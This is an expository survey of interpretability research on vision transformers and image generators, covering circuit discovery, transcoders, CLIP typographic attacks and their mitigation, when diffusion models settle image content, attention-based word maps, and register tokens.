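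Most of the direct contribution to the output came from attention in the last few layers. The method describes a head in words by searching a large collection of text descriptions for a small set whose vectors account for most of the variation in that head's output. For some heads, nearly all the descriptions were about colours, and for others they were about shapes, numbers of objects or places. Many heads had no clear theme. The method counts only what a head writes directly to the output. A head in an early layer that finds edges for later layers to use would seem to contribute almost nothing, so the decomposition shows the last step of recognition better than the earlier steps.

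### Following features from layer to layer

More recent methods use sparse features in place of heads or units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains a TopK sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. It then treats the features as the nodes of a network and estimates how strongly each one affects the features in the next layer. The importance of the connection from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* is

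*I*(*u* → *d*) = (∂*m*/∂*d*) (∂*d*/∂*u*) (*u* − *u*′)

where *m* is the score of the target class relative to the average class and *u*′ is the median strength of *u* over the dataset. For example, if *u* is 2 above its median, each unit of *u* raises *d* by 0.5, and each unit of *d* raises the score by 3, the importance is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. This is attribution patching applied to a single connection. To keep the result small enough to read, the method averages each feature over all patches. It picks the few most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that matter most to *those*, and so on back to the start.

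For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and narrow to round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it persists to the final layer. A circuit for a curve feature progresses from colour contrast to lines to curves, much as in InceptionV1, although the two models' architectures have little in common.

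The study measures *faithfulness* as the share of the class score that the circuit preserves when the features outside it are set to their medians. If the score is 9 for the full model, 7 for the circuit and 1 with every feature at its median, the faithfulness is (7 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

| Circuit made of | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
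|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

Features clearly do better than units here. A second test, which removes the circuit and leaves the rest, is much less informative. In the supervised ViT, removing the selected features lowered the score by 99.6%, but removing randomly chosen features also lowered it by 78.1%.

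The circuits also helped find mistakes. The one for "freight car" combines features for containers, wheels and graffiti, because many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti. Using one picture per class, the researchers found and removed an unwanted feature like graffiti for each of seven classes. The model became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). A method that analyses each class's entire training set reached 0.917.

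This simple circuit skips over attention and the MLPs. It can show that green and round features lead to a Granny Smith feature, but not which component combined them or how information moved between patches. Many of the strongest connections link features with nearly the same direction, which suggests that the residual stream is carrying a feature forward.

### Transcoders

A *transcoder* describes one of the skipped parts, the MLP. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, it takes the MLP's *input* and predicts its *output*:

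*z* = φ(*xE*),  *ŷ* = *zW*

Here *x* is the MLP's input, *E* is the encoder, φ keeps only a few entries, *z* contains the feature strengths and *W* is the decoder. Training makes *ŷ* as close as possible to the real output *y*. Because the transcoder approximates the MLP, researchers can replace the MLP with it and run the model. *DifFRACT* (2026) used transcoders in an image generator and found that the transcoders were at least as accurate as autoencoders of equal sparsity.

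Transcoders make it easier to calculate how one feature affects another. A feature with strength 2 and the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) adds (1.2, 1.6) to the residual stream. If a later feature has the encoder direction (1, 0), it receives 1.2 from the first feature along the direct path. Other paths go through attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) handles these by fixing the attention weights, and all other nonlinear steps, at the values they had for the given input. Each contribution is then a simple product, and the result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why one patch attended to another.

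*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* uses transcoders to identify which concrete things lead a model to recognise an abstract concept. It first finds a small set of transcoder features that reproduces the model's prediction, then matches each feature to labelled objects. Its transcoders keep 1,024 features active at a time, so the code is far less sparse than most described so far.

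Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested a version in which the features of one layer can also write to the outputs of all later MLPs. This *cross-layer transcoder* predicts the output of layer *j* as

*ŷ<sub>j</sub>* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1→*j*</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>2→*j*</sub> + … + *z<sub>j</sub>W*<sub>*j*→*j*</sub>

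They trained it on CLIP with 128 active features per token and used it to replace the MLPs. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the smaller of their two CLIP models originally had an accuracy of 80.4%. Accuracy was 80.9% with all 12 MLPs replaced for the CLS token only, and 80.4% with the last five replaced for all tokens, but it fell to 68.9% with all 12 replaced for all tokens. Ordinary transcoders did about equally well, at 70.1% in the last case.

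The result for the CLS token overstates how much of the model's computation the transcoders capture, because the original MLPs still processed every patch and CLS could collect their results through attention. The drop to 68.9% is a fairer measure of what the transcoders miss, and it comes mostly from errors in early layers that build up through later ones.

Because the formula is a sum, we can also divide a prediction among the layers. Suppose two layers contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2), for a total of (4, 2). The dot products of each contribution with the total are 12 and 8, so the layers' shares are 12/20 = 0.6 and 8/20 = 0.4. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that each layer's prediction for patches came mainly from its own features, while its prediction for CLS came from features throughout the network. When they predicted the final MLP's output without the layer that had the largest share,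 accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. With only the four layers that had the largest shares, accuracy was 80.6%.

These shares describe the transcoder, though, and the real MLP in the last layer receives only its own layer's input. A large share for an early layer means its features are enough to predict part of the later output, but the original model may process them further in the layers between. The transcoders also don't replace attention, so they can't explain how the model combines parts of an object that lie in different patches.

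### Finding connections that are enough

Vi-CD, the method in *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), includes attention. It represents the transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs rather than features. An edge connects one node to a later one if the later node reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream. To reduce the number of edges, all heads in a block share one input node but keep separate outputs.

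To find the circuit for a class such as "zebra", Vi-CD needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the zebra. For each class, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly and paired each with a copy in which software had replaced the animal with plausible background. They call the original the clean input, *x*, and the copy the corrupted input, *x̃*.

Vi-CD then runs the model with clean signals on the edges in the circuit and corrupted signals on all others. If *r<sub>u</sub>*(*x*) is what node *u* writes to the residual stream for the clean picture, node *v* receives

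in<sub>*v*</sub> = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> [*i<sub>uv</sub>* *r<sub>u</sub>*(*x*) + (1 − *i<sub>uv</sub>*) *r<sub>u</sub>*(*x̃*)]

where *i<sub>uv</sub>* is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three nodes write 3, 2 and 1 for the clean picture and 0, 1 and 1 for the corrupted one. With all three edges in the circuit, *v* receives 6. With only the first, it receives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

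The search starts with every edge in the circuit and removes them one at a time. If removing an edge changes the target class's score by less than a set threshold, the edge stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. The third edge in the example would always be removed, because it carries the same signal with and without the zebra. The search therefore removes edges that carry only background information, even if the model uses the savannah to recognise zebras.

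A circuit *E<sub>C</sub>* counts as faithful if performance on the task, *M*, falls by no more than a small amount ε compared with the full set of edges *E*:

*M*(*E*) − *M*(*E<sub>C</sub>*) ≤ ε

Here *M* is classification accuracy, chosen to differ from the pruning score so that the search isn't evaluated on the quantity it optimised. Żukowska and colleagues chose thresholds that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance.

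Vi-CD was compared with two faster methods from research on language models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from a single gradient, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The three methods ranked in the same order on OpenCLIP. Vi-CD is slower because it has to test each edge at least once, but the comparison suggests that gradient estimates are a poor substitute for real interventions in these models.

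The accuracy figures come only from pictures of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would also score well. In a further experiment that partly addresses this problem, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes, and the merged circuit could distinguish pictures of the two without further training.

The connections in a faithful circuit are enough to recognise the object when everything else behaves as if the object were missing, but the circuit doesn't show what those connections do. An edge from a head to an MLP carries a list of 768 numbers for every patch, and these could represent stripes, legs, the outline of an animal or all of these at once. Nobody could rebuild a zebra detector from a Vi-CD circuit the way Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the curve detectors.

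Edges outside the circuit may also help the model recognise the class. When Żukowska and colleagues searched 20 times for the same class with different photographs, they got different circuits. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common would score 80/120, or 0.67. Edges from attention heads varied most, and using more photographs made the circuits more consistent. Żukowska and colleagues think that the model has several overlapping ways to recognise a class. This is plausible, but some of the variation comes from the method, because small differences early in the search affect every later decision. Either way, it would be wrong to call any one of these results *the* circuit for a class such as zebras. The overlap between classes does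 make sense, since the circuits for two breeds of corgi share many edges and the circuit for revolvers is closest to those for rifles.

### Text that misleads CLIP

Written text can make CLIP misclassify an object, as the dollar signs did with the picture of a dog. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. In the best-known example, Goh and colleagues taped a paper label reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty. Text can also help CLIP classify correctly. When Stanislav Fort added the correct label as text to small pictures from a standard test set, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 100%.

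Shah objects to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. The test allows only one label for a picture that contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and CLIP may well represent both. Shah later cited evidence that better-worded captions make these errors much less common. The attack is still a problem for anyone who uses CLIP as an ordinary classifier.

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to find the edges that carry the misleading text in OpenCLIP. They reversed the usual arrangement, using the picture with text as the clean input and the same picture without it as the corrupted one. With text around the border, "orange" changed the classification 83.2% of the time and "projectile" never did, so they used 13 words that were effective.

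For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average difference *v* between its outputs with and without text, after scaling the outputs to equal length. They then removed part of that direction from the component's output *h* at each patch:

*h*′ = *h* − α ReLU(*c*) *v*,  with *c* = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

If *h* is (3, 1), *v* is (1, 0) and the strength α is 0.5, then *c* is 3 and the new output is (1.5, 1). Because of the ReLU, an output that points away from the text direction doesn't change. The table shows the results before and after this change, averaged over the words.

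| Text in the picture | Attack succeeds | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues reported results at the strength that cut successful attacks by 90%, so the first column matters less than the accuracy lost on pictures without text. Achieving that cut lowered this accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points for text inside the picture, but by 7 for text around the border. Accuracy on the attacked pictures also stayed below the normal level in all three cases, so removing the text direction doesn't fully restore the information about the object.

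Steering along random sets of edges of the same size damaged accuracy about as much as steering along the circuit, but reduced the attacks' success far less. When Żukowska and colleagues used only edges from outside the circuit, strong steering up to the middle layers made the attacks more successful. The circuit therefore picks out connections that matter for this error.

The difference was smaller in a second test, where the misleading words were in the captions. OpenCLIP had to find the right caption for a harmless picture, and some of the wrong captions had words for weapons added. It chose such a caption for 11.7% of the pictures. Steering along the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this to about 5%, but steering along random edges also lowered it, to about 9%. So roughly 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

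## When does an image generator settle what it will draw?

An image generator builds a picture over dozens of denoising steps, and the early intermediate results look like noise or a blur. Researchers want to know how early they can read the finished picture's content from the activations, and how late they can still change it. A property is *readable* at a step if a probe or another tool can extract it from the activations there, and *fixed* if interventions from that step on no longer change it. A property can be readable before it is fixed. For example, the activations at step 6 may show that a dog will stand on the left, while an intervention at step 7 could still move it to the right.

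Whether a property is fixed also depends on the intervention, such as a new prompt or an edited activation. Many samplers add no new randomness after the start, so without an intervention, the initial noise and the prompt determine every detail of the picture before the first step.

### Early findings in U-Nets

The early studies examined U-Nets. A U-Net's bottleneck is the part with the coarsest grid, and researchers call the space of its activations *h-space*. Yamamoto and colleagues credit Kwon, Jeong and Uh's *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* with finding directions in h-space that keep the same meaning from one denoising step to the next. Moving the activations along one of these directions edits an attribute of the picture.

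In 2023, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg showed in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that linear probes can read the depth of the scene and the outline of the main object at early steps, when the picture still looks like noise. This is evidence about what can be read at a given step, and later studies have found readable information at the start of the run.

### Predicting the layout during the first step

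Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, examined the network's first pass, when its input is pure noise. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net that took 50 steps in their set-up, and recorded what three attention blocks at or near the bottleneck add to the activations at the start, middle and end of the run. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each block and time, each with 5,120 features, and used the features to predict where objects would appear:

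1. Generate pictures from 40,000 prompts, then use standard detection and segmentation models to outline and name the objects in them.
2. Give a feature the name of an object if the area where the feature is active matches the object's area with an intersection over union above 0.5.
3. For a new picture, take the strongest features at each position and convert their names into a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for related words.
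4. Mark the positions whose vector is close to that of a noun in the prompt, such as "church". The marked area is the predicted outline.

On 5,000 new prompts, the outlines predicted from the bottleneck during the first pass had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. Two areas of equal size have that score when about 41% of each overlaps the other. The network's estimate of the picture at this point shows nothing recognisable.

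This rough prediction uses a grid of only 8 × 8 positions. Some of the overlap could come from how images are usually composed, since a method that always put the sky at the top and people in the middle would also score above zero. On the other hand, the SAEs for these activations explain only 56% to 63% of the variance, so the network may represent more of the layout than the features capture.

The predictions improved until about the middle of the run and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout is mostly final by then, although the score may have stopped rising because the automatic outlines used as the reference were often less accurate than the predictions. Features also became more specific. In one picture, the predicted area for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last step, probably because more specific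 features then represented those parts.

### Different layers hold different information

Researchers can also read different information in different parts of the network. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram added noise to existing photographs, ran them through several diffusion models with an empty prompt, and trained SAEs and small classifiers on the activations. Their noise scale ran from 0 for a clean picture to 1,000 for pure noise.

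In Stable Diffusion 1.5, features at the bottleneck grouped pet photographs by coarse properties such as posture (dogs seen from the side, for example). Two blocks later, in the expanding half of the U-Net, features responded to single breeds, and features in the next block responded to textures such as grass. At noise level 25, a classifier also identified the breed more accurately from the block with the breed features (88.6%) than from the bottleneck (70.0%).

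The best layer and noise level depend on the task. For a dataset of very different objects, such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck features matched the categories best, at noise level 200 instead of 25. Coarse shape is probably enough to tell an elephant from a ship, and it survives more noise than the details of a dog's coat. Kim and colleagues measured this match by the spread of the category numbers among a feature's top images, which is a weak measure because the numbering is arbitrary.

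In a diffusion transformer, the breed could be read most accurately from the middle of the network. Accuracy at block 14 was 88.6% at noise level 25, the same as at the best U-Net block, but at level 200 it fell to 83.0%, compared with 86.9% for the U-Net. Kim and colleagues found no posture features in the transformer and suggest that its architecture favours spatial information less than a U-Net's does. But they averaged the activations over all positions before training the SAEs, which discards much of the information about layout, so the absence of posture features is weak evidence that a transformer doesn't represent layout.

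All of these results concern what can be read from a model's activations when the picture already exists. A noisy photograph of a beagle still contains traces of the beagle, but a generator that starts from pure noise has no such picture to recover, so its activations at the same noise level may contain different information.

### Asking the activations questions

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. Yamamoto and colleagues built a more general tool, the *Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle* (DAO), a language model that takes an image generator's activations partway through generation and answers questions about the finished picture.

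They generated 500,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and recorded the patch activations after blocks 8, 14 and 20 at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. More noise remains at these steps than if it decreased evenly over the 28 steps. In the flow-matching formula, the noise has a weight of 0.913 at step 6, 0.765 at step 13 and 0.465 at step 21, so the clean picture contributes less than a tenth of the mix at step 6.

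The DAO consists of a small convolutional network and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The network compresses the 1,024 patch activations into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of a question. Llama then writes an answer. Yamamoto and colleagues trained both parts together on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs, with a separate DAO for each of the three steps.

Another language model wrote the question-answer pairs from the prompts and the finished pictures. Some questions are about details in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing. Others are about details of the picture that the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one such question is what colour the letter is, and the answer is dark green. Yamamoto and colleagues discarded picture-specific questions whose answers a language model could confidently guess without seeing the prompt or the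 picture.

They tested the DAO on 1,000 new pictures with 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, a vision-language model of similar size, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, answered the same questions using the picture decoded from the generator's current estimate. In one control, the DAO received no activations, and in the other it received activations from a different picture. The table shows accuracy at step 6, as judged by the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash.

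| Basis for the answer | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Decoded picture, read by the vision-language model | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Correct activations, read by the DAO | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The controls matter most in the last column, where more than a third of the answers are right without any information about the picture. The correct activations add about 31 percentage points to that, and the decoded picture adds only about 8. The DAO also beat the vision-language model and both controls at steps 13 and 21, though its lead over the vision-language model was especially large early in the run. Across the three steps, its accuracy stayed roughly the same on details from the prompt and tended to rise on the other details.

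To test whether the DAO was only guessing from a copy of the prompt in the activations, Yamamoto and colleagues compared it with a language model given the prompt and with the vision-language model given both the prompt and the decoded picture. Both models answered roughly 80% to 90% of the questions about the prompt correctly. On details that the prompt leaves open, the DAO did better than either model at all three steps, so it must have read something about the particular picture from the activations.

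The comparison with the vision-language model is less convincing, because the DAO had learned from hundreds of thousands of pictures at this stage, while the vision-language model had no special training on blurred estimates. With the same training, it might have extracted more from them. The results clearly show that the activations contain details of the finished picture at step 6, but they are weaker evidence that the decoded estimate lacks these details.

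#### The order in which details become readable

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions about unstated details into 12 categories and compared the DAO's accuracy at steps 6, 13 and 21. Accuracy improved little for the placement and presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint, which suggests that these were already readable at step 6. It improved much more for textures, the exact identity of objects, clothing, hair and colours. Most of the improvement for material and colour came between steps 6 and 13, while most of the improvement for the number of objects came between steps 13 and 21.

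The early layout result agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues found in a U-Net. But a small improvement can also mean that a question was already easy. Questions about whether an object is present usually need only a yes or a no, so guessing works better for them than for questions about an animal's species. Low accuracy at an early step may mean that the information is absent or that the DAO can't extract it. The second explanation is plausible for counting, because the number of objects depends on many patches at once and the DAO compresses all the patches into 64 vectors.

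Yamamoto and colleagues trained the DAO on one generator with one random seed, and used two language models to judge all the answers. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of the DAO's answers at step 6, but no human checked them.

### Steering a generator through the oracle

If the DAO relied on accidental patterns in the activations, changing the generator to produce different answers would not change the pictures in the intended way. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training a small set of extra weights for the generator, while the DAO stayed frozen. For each question, they chose a desired answer *a*<sup>+</sup>, such as "Pencil", and an undesired one *a*<sup>−</sup>, such as "Photography", and minimised

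ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), with *d* = ℓ(*a*<sup>+</sup>) − ℓ(*a*<sup>−</sup>)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the DAO gives to an answer. If ℓ is −3 for "Pencil" and −1 for "Photography", *d* is −2 and the loss is about 2.13. With the two values swapped, the loss falls to about 0.13. A second term kept the DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original ones.

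They trained the weights with activations from step 6 and tested eight attributes, including watercolour, anime, rain and golden-hour light. A language model judged whether each picture had the attribute. Since a method could add the attribute by replacing the whole scene, they compared methods under the same limit on average change to the pictures, measured with DreamSim, which scores how different two pictures look to people. One of the two other methods used the same training but read the decoded picture with the vision-language model. The other, Concept Sliders, is trained on pairs of opposite phrases added to the prompt.

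| Limit on average change | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 57% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 76% | 81% |

The DAO's advantage is large when the picture may change only a little, and it shrinks as more change is allowed. At the strictest limit, the DAO was best for every attribute except one of the eight, a minimal composition with a plain background. Yamamoto and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for the results, so all these rates may be somewhat too high.

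They also used the DAO to find which components of the generator matter for an attribute. They generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether a door was red or blue, and used gradients through the DAO to score 1,375 attention and MLP components. Then they copied the outputs of the highest-scoring components from one run into the other. Copying four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases and copying 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 8% and 13% for random components. The MLPs in the earliest blocks scored highly for every attribute, while most of the other important components differed between attributes. Attention to the prompt's tokens contributed less at later steps.

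Both experiments show that what the DAO reads is connected to what the generator draws, but they don't show when a property becomes fixed, because the extra weights and the copied outputs acted at all 28 steps. Finding out when requires interventions confined to one part of the run.

### Changing features partway through a run

Tinaz and colleagues intervened in this way on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They divided the run into an early stage (the first 40%), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final stage (the last 20%), and changed the bottleneck activations in one stage at a time.

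To move an object, they added the directions of its SAE features at every position in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added the direction of a single feature, such as a cartoon look, at every position. A move succeeded if the object's centre ended up in the chosen quarter, which happens 25% of the time by chance. A style edit succeeded if the picture's CLIP similarity to the target concept increased. The last column gives the average change in the picture after a style edit, measured with LPIPS, another score for visible difference.

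| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeds | Change after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

The first row gives the clearest evidence that a layout can be readable before it is fixed. Tinaz and colleagues could already predict the rough layout from the first pass, yet an intervention in the early stage moved the object to the chosen place 80% of the time. By the middle stage, the layout was easier to read and this intervention barely worked. In one picture, adding the feature for "book" to the top left quarter turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book filling most of the scene stayed where it was.

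Differences in intervention strength complicate the comparison between stages. For moving objects, the strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. These numbers are not directly comparable because each stage has its own SAE, but a stronger intervention in the middle stage might have moved more objects. It might also have ruined the images, since the strength used there already caused visible distortions.

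The success rates for style overstate how well the edits worked. Any increase in similarity, however small, counts as a success, so an edit that changed the picture at random would succeed about half the time. In the early stage, style edits rearranged the whole scene without giving it the intended style, and in the final stage they changed little more than fine texture. The middle stage is the best time to change the style with this method. Similarity rose by an average of 0.021 in that stage and about 0.007 in the other two, a bigger difference than the success rates suggest.

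### Switching the prompt during a run

A more natural way to test whether something is fixed is to change the prompt partway through generation. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, did this for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five generators. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step and let the run finish. A vision-language model then checked whether the person was old. They repeated this with 100 random seeds for each switching step, after discarding seeds that produced an old person from the first prompt alone.

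The resulting curve gives the chance of success for each switching point. Sammani and colleagues summarise it by τ<sub>50</sub>, the share of the run that must remain for the switch to succeed at least half the time. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, τ<sub>50</sub> is 0.69 for physical traits and 0.53 for accessories such as glasses, so one can add a trait with a 50% chance of success until 31% of the run is over, and an accessory until 47%. In the older SDXL, one can add an accessory with the same chance until 59% of the run is over.

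In all five generators, a new prompt could change properties of the whole scene (style, time of day, weather, season and colour) only early in the run. It could change age and gender until around the middle, and accessories until later still. The two flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, generally stopped responding to new prompts earlier and more abruptly than the others. The order of the concepts is more reliable than comparisons between models, because models can have very different amounts of noise left at the same point in the run.

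The same concept can also have different deadlines in different scenes. In SDXL, switching prompts partway through generation could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and medical scrubs to a person in a hospital later than to one in the street. This is probably because a half-finished image of a playground needs fewer changes to include a baby. The deadline therefore depends on how far the picture has already moved away from the new prompt, not just on the concept.

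Removing a concept tended to become impossible considerably earlier than adding one. Sammani and colleagues suggest that starting with the concept commits the generator to it from the first steps. The two tests are also unequal, because switching the prompt to "an old person" pushes the image towards old age, while switching it back to "a person" only removes the mention of age, and an old person still fits that prompt.

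When a picture is edited this way, an earlier switch produces the new concept more reliably but changes more of the rest of the picture. In SDXL, the best compromise was to switch when the new concept had a 50% to 70% chance of appearing. Switching at the 50% point kept the edited pictures closer to the originals than two established editing methods did, and the pictures matched the new prompt at least as well.

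Colour is among the first properties that a new prompt can no longer change, yet the DAO became much better at identifying it after step 6. This apparent conflict may reflect a difference in the tests. Sammani and colleagues asked about the colour of a table, which fills a large part of the picture, while the DAO also had to name the colours of small things such as hats. Steps 6 to 13 also span 21% to 46% of the run, so the period in which colours become readable may overlap with the one in which they become fixed.

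The studies disagree about when style becomes fixed. Sammani and colleagues found that a new prompt has to be introduced early in the run to change the style, but Tinaz and colleagues changed it best in the middle, by adding a style feature directly at every position. That may be a stronger push than a few new words in the prompt, and could still change a picture when new words no longer can. The two studies also used different generators, and Tinaz and colleagues counted any shift towards the style as a success, while Sammani and colleagues required a recognisable sketch or painting.

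## How do the words of a prompt reach the picture?

In text-to-image generators, the words of a prompt affect the picture through attention, which assigns each word a weight for each patch of the image. These weights are easy to record and display, so researchers have used them since 2022 to show which word affects which part of a picture. In newer generators, however, most of the attention can go to tokens unrelated to the prompt's content.

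### Cross-attention in U-Nets

In a U-Net such as Stable Diffusion's, image patches get information from the prompt through *cross-attention*. It works like the attention between patches in a ViT, except that only the queries come from the patches. The keys and values come from the prompt's tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a patch's query has a scaled score of 2 with the key for "bear" and 0 with the key for "bird". The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the patch receives mostly the value of "bear". The tokens don't change, so every layer uses the same encoded prompt.

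Hertz, Mokady and colleagues showed in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) that these weights strongly influence the layout. They generated a picture of a lemon cake with Google's Imagen, then ran the model again from the same noise with a different cake in the prompt. In the second run, they replaced the attention weights with those from the first but kept the new prompt's values. The new cake had the same structure as the old one. When they used the same noise without copying the weights, the composition was very different.

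Copying the weights at every step can constrain the picture too much. When Hertz and colleagues did this while changing "bicycle" to "car", the model still drew a bicycle. Copying the weights only in the early steps allowed the shape to change to a car's, which fits the evidence that generators settle the layout early. Scaling a single word's weights adjusted its effect, for example making the ball in "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy.

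### Maps of words

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) turned the weights into a heat map for each word. Their method, DAAM, enlarges each layer's weight maps to the size of the picture and sums them over heads, layers and denoising steps. To get an outline, it keeps the pixels whose total is at least a set fraction, such as 0.4, of the maximum.

DAAM's word maps were tested on Stable Diffusion 2.0 pictures in which the objects named by nouns had been outlined by hand. For common objects, the maps and the outlines had an average intersection over union of 64.8%, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole picture and about 80% for models trained to outline objects. People also rated the maps for 2,800 words on a five-point scale. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

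The maps also helped explain some errors. The prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" tended to produce only one of the animals, and the maps of related nouns like these overlapped more than those of unrelated nouns. Adjectives had high weights far outside the area of the noun they described. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed, which suggests that the broad maps reflect a real effect.

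DAAM treats all attention heads alike, although some respond to particular kinds of concept much more than others. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) therefore scores the heads by their relevance to a concept before combining their maps.

### Joint attention and words outside the prompt

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead use *joint attention*, which puts text tokens and image patches in a single sequence, so each patch divides its attention among all the text tokens and patches. The text tokens also receive information from the patches, so they change from block to block. By block 30, the token for "apple" may contain much more than the word's original encoding.

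This makes it hard to map a word that isn't in the prompt, because adding it would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by adding *concept tokens* for words such as "dragon" or "sky". The network processes these tokens with the same weights as the prompt's tokens. The concept tokens attend to the patches and to one another, but the patches and the prompt's tokens don't attend to them, so the picture stays the same.

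The method also builds its maps from attention outputs rather than attention weights. In each layer, it takes the dot product of a patch's output and each concept token's output, then applies a softmax across the concepts. If a patch's output is (2, 1), and the outputs for "dragon" and "sky" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 2 and 1, and the patch counts as 73% dragon. The final map averages these results over several layers.

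Helbling and colleagues tested this on photographs with added noise. The table shows the average intersection over union with labelled outlines.

| Method and generator | Pictures with one main object | Pictures with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0% | 51.4% |
| Attention weights, FLUX | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6% | 11.0% |

When the concept tokens could not attend to anything, the score on the first set of pictures fell from 71.0% to 35.7%. A concept token therefore needs to collect information from the picture before it can locate the concept. Like a probe, the map shows where FLUX represents a dragon. It can't show that the word "dragon" in a prompt caused those patches to represent one, because the concept tokens don't influence the picture.

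### Registers

Transformers can also use tokens for purposes unrelated to their original content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues discovered this in image-recognition models (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. Most of these tokens came from uniform background areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show.

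Linear probes showed that these tokens had lost much of their local information. A probe identified a patch's position 22.8% of the time from a long token and 41.7% of the time from a normal one. But a single long token was much better for classifying the whole picture, with 79.1% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model detects redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole picture.

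When models were retrained with a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that belong to no patch, the long patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became much cleaner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead removes the long tokens from already trained models by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

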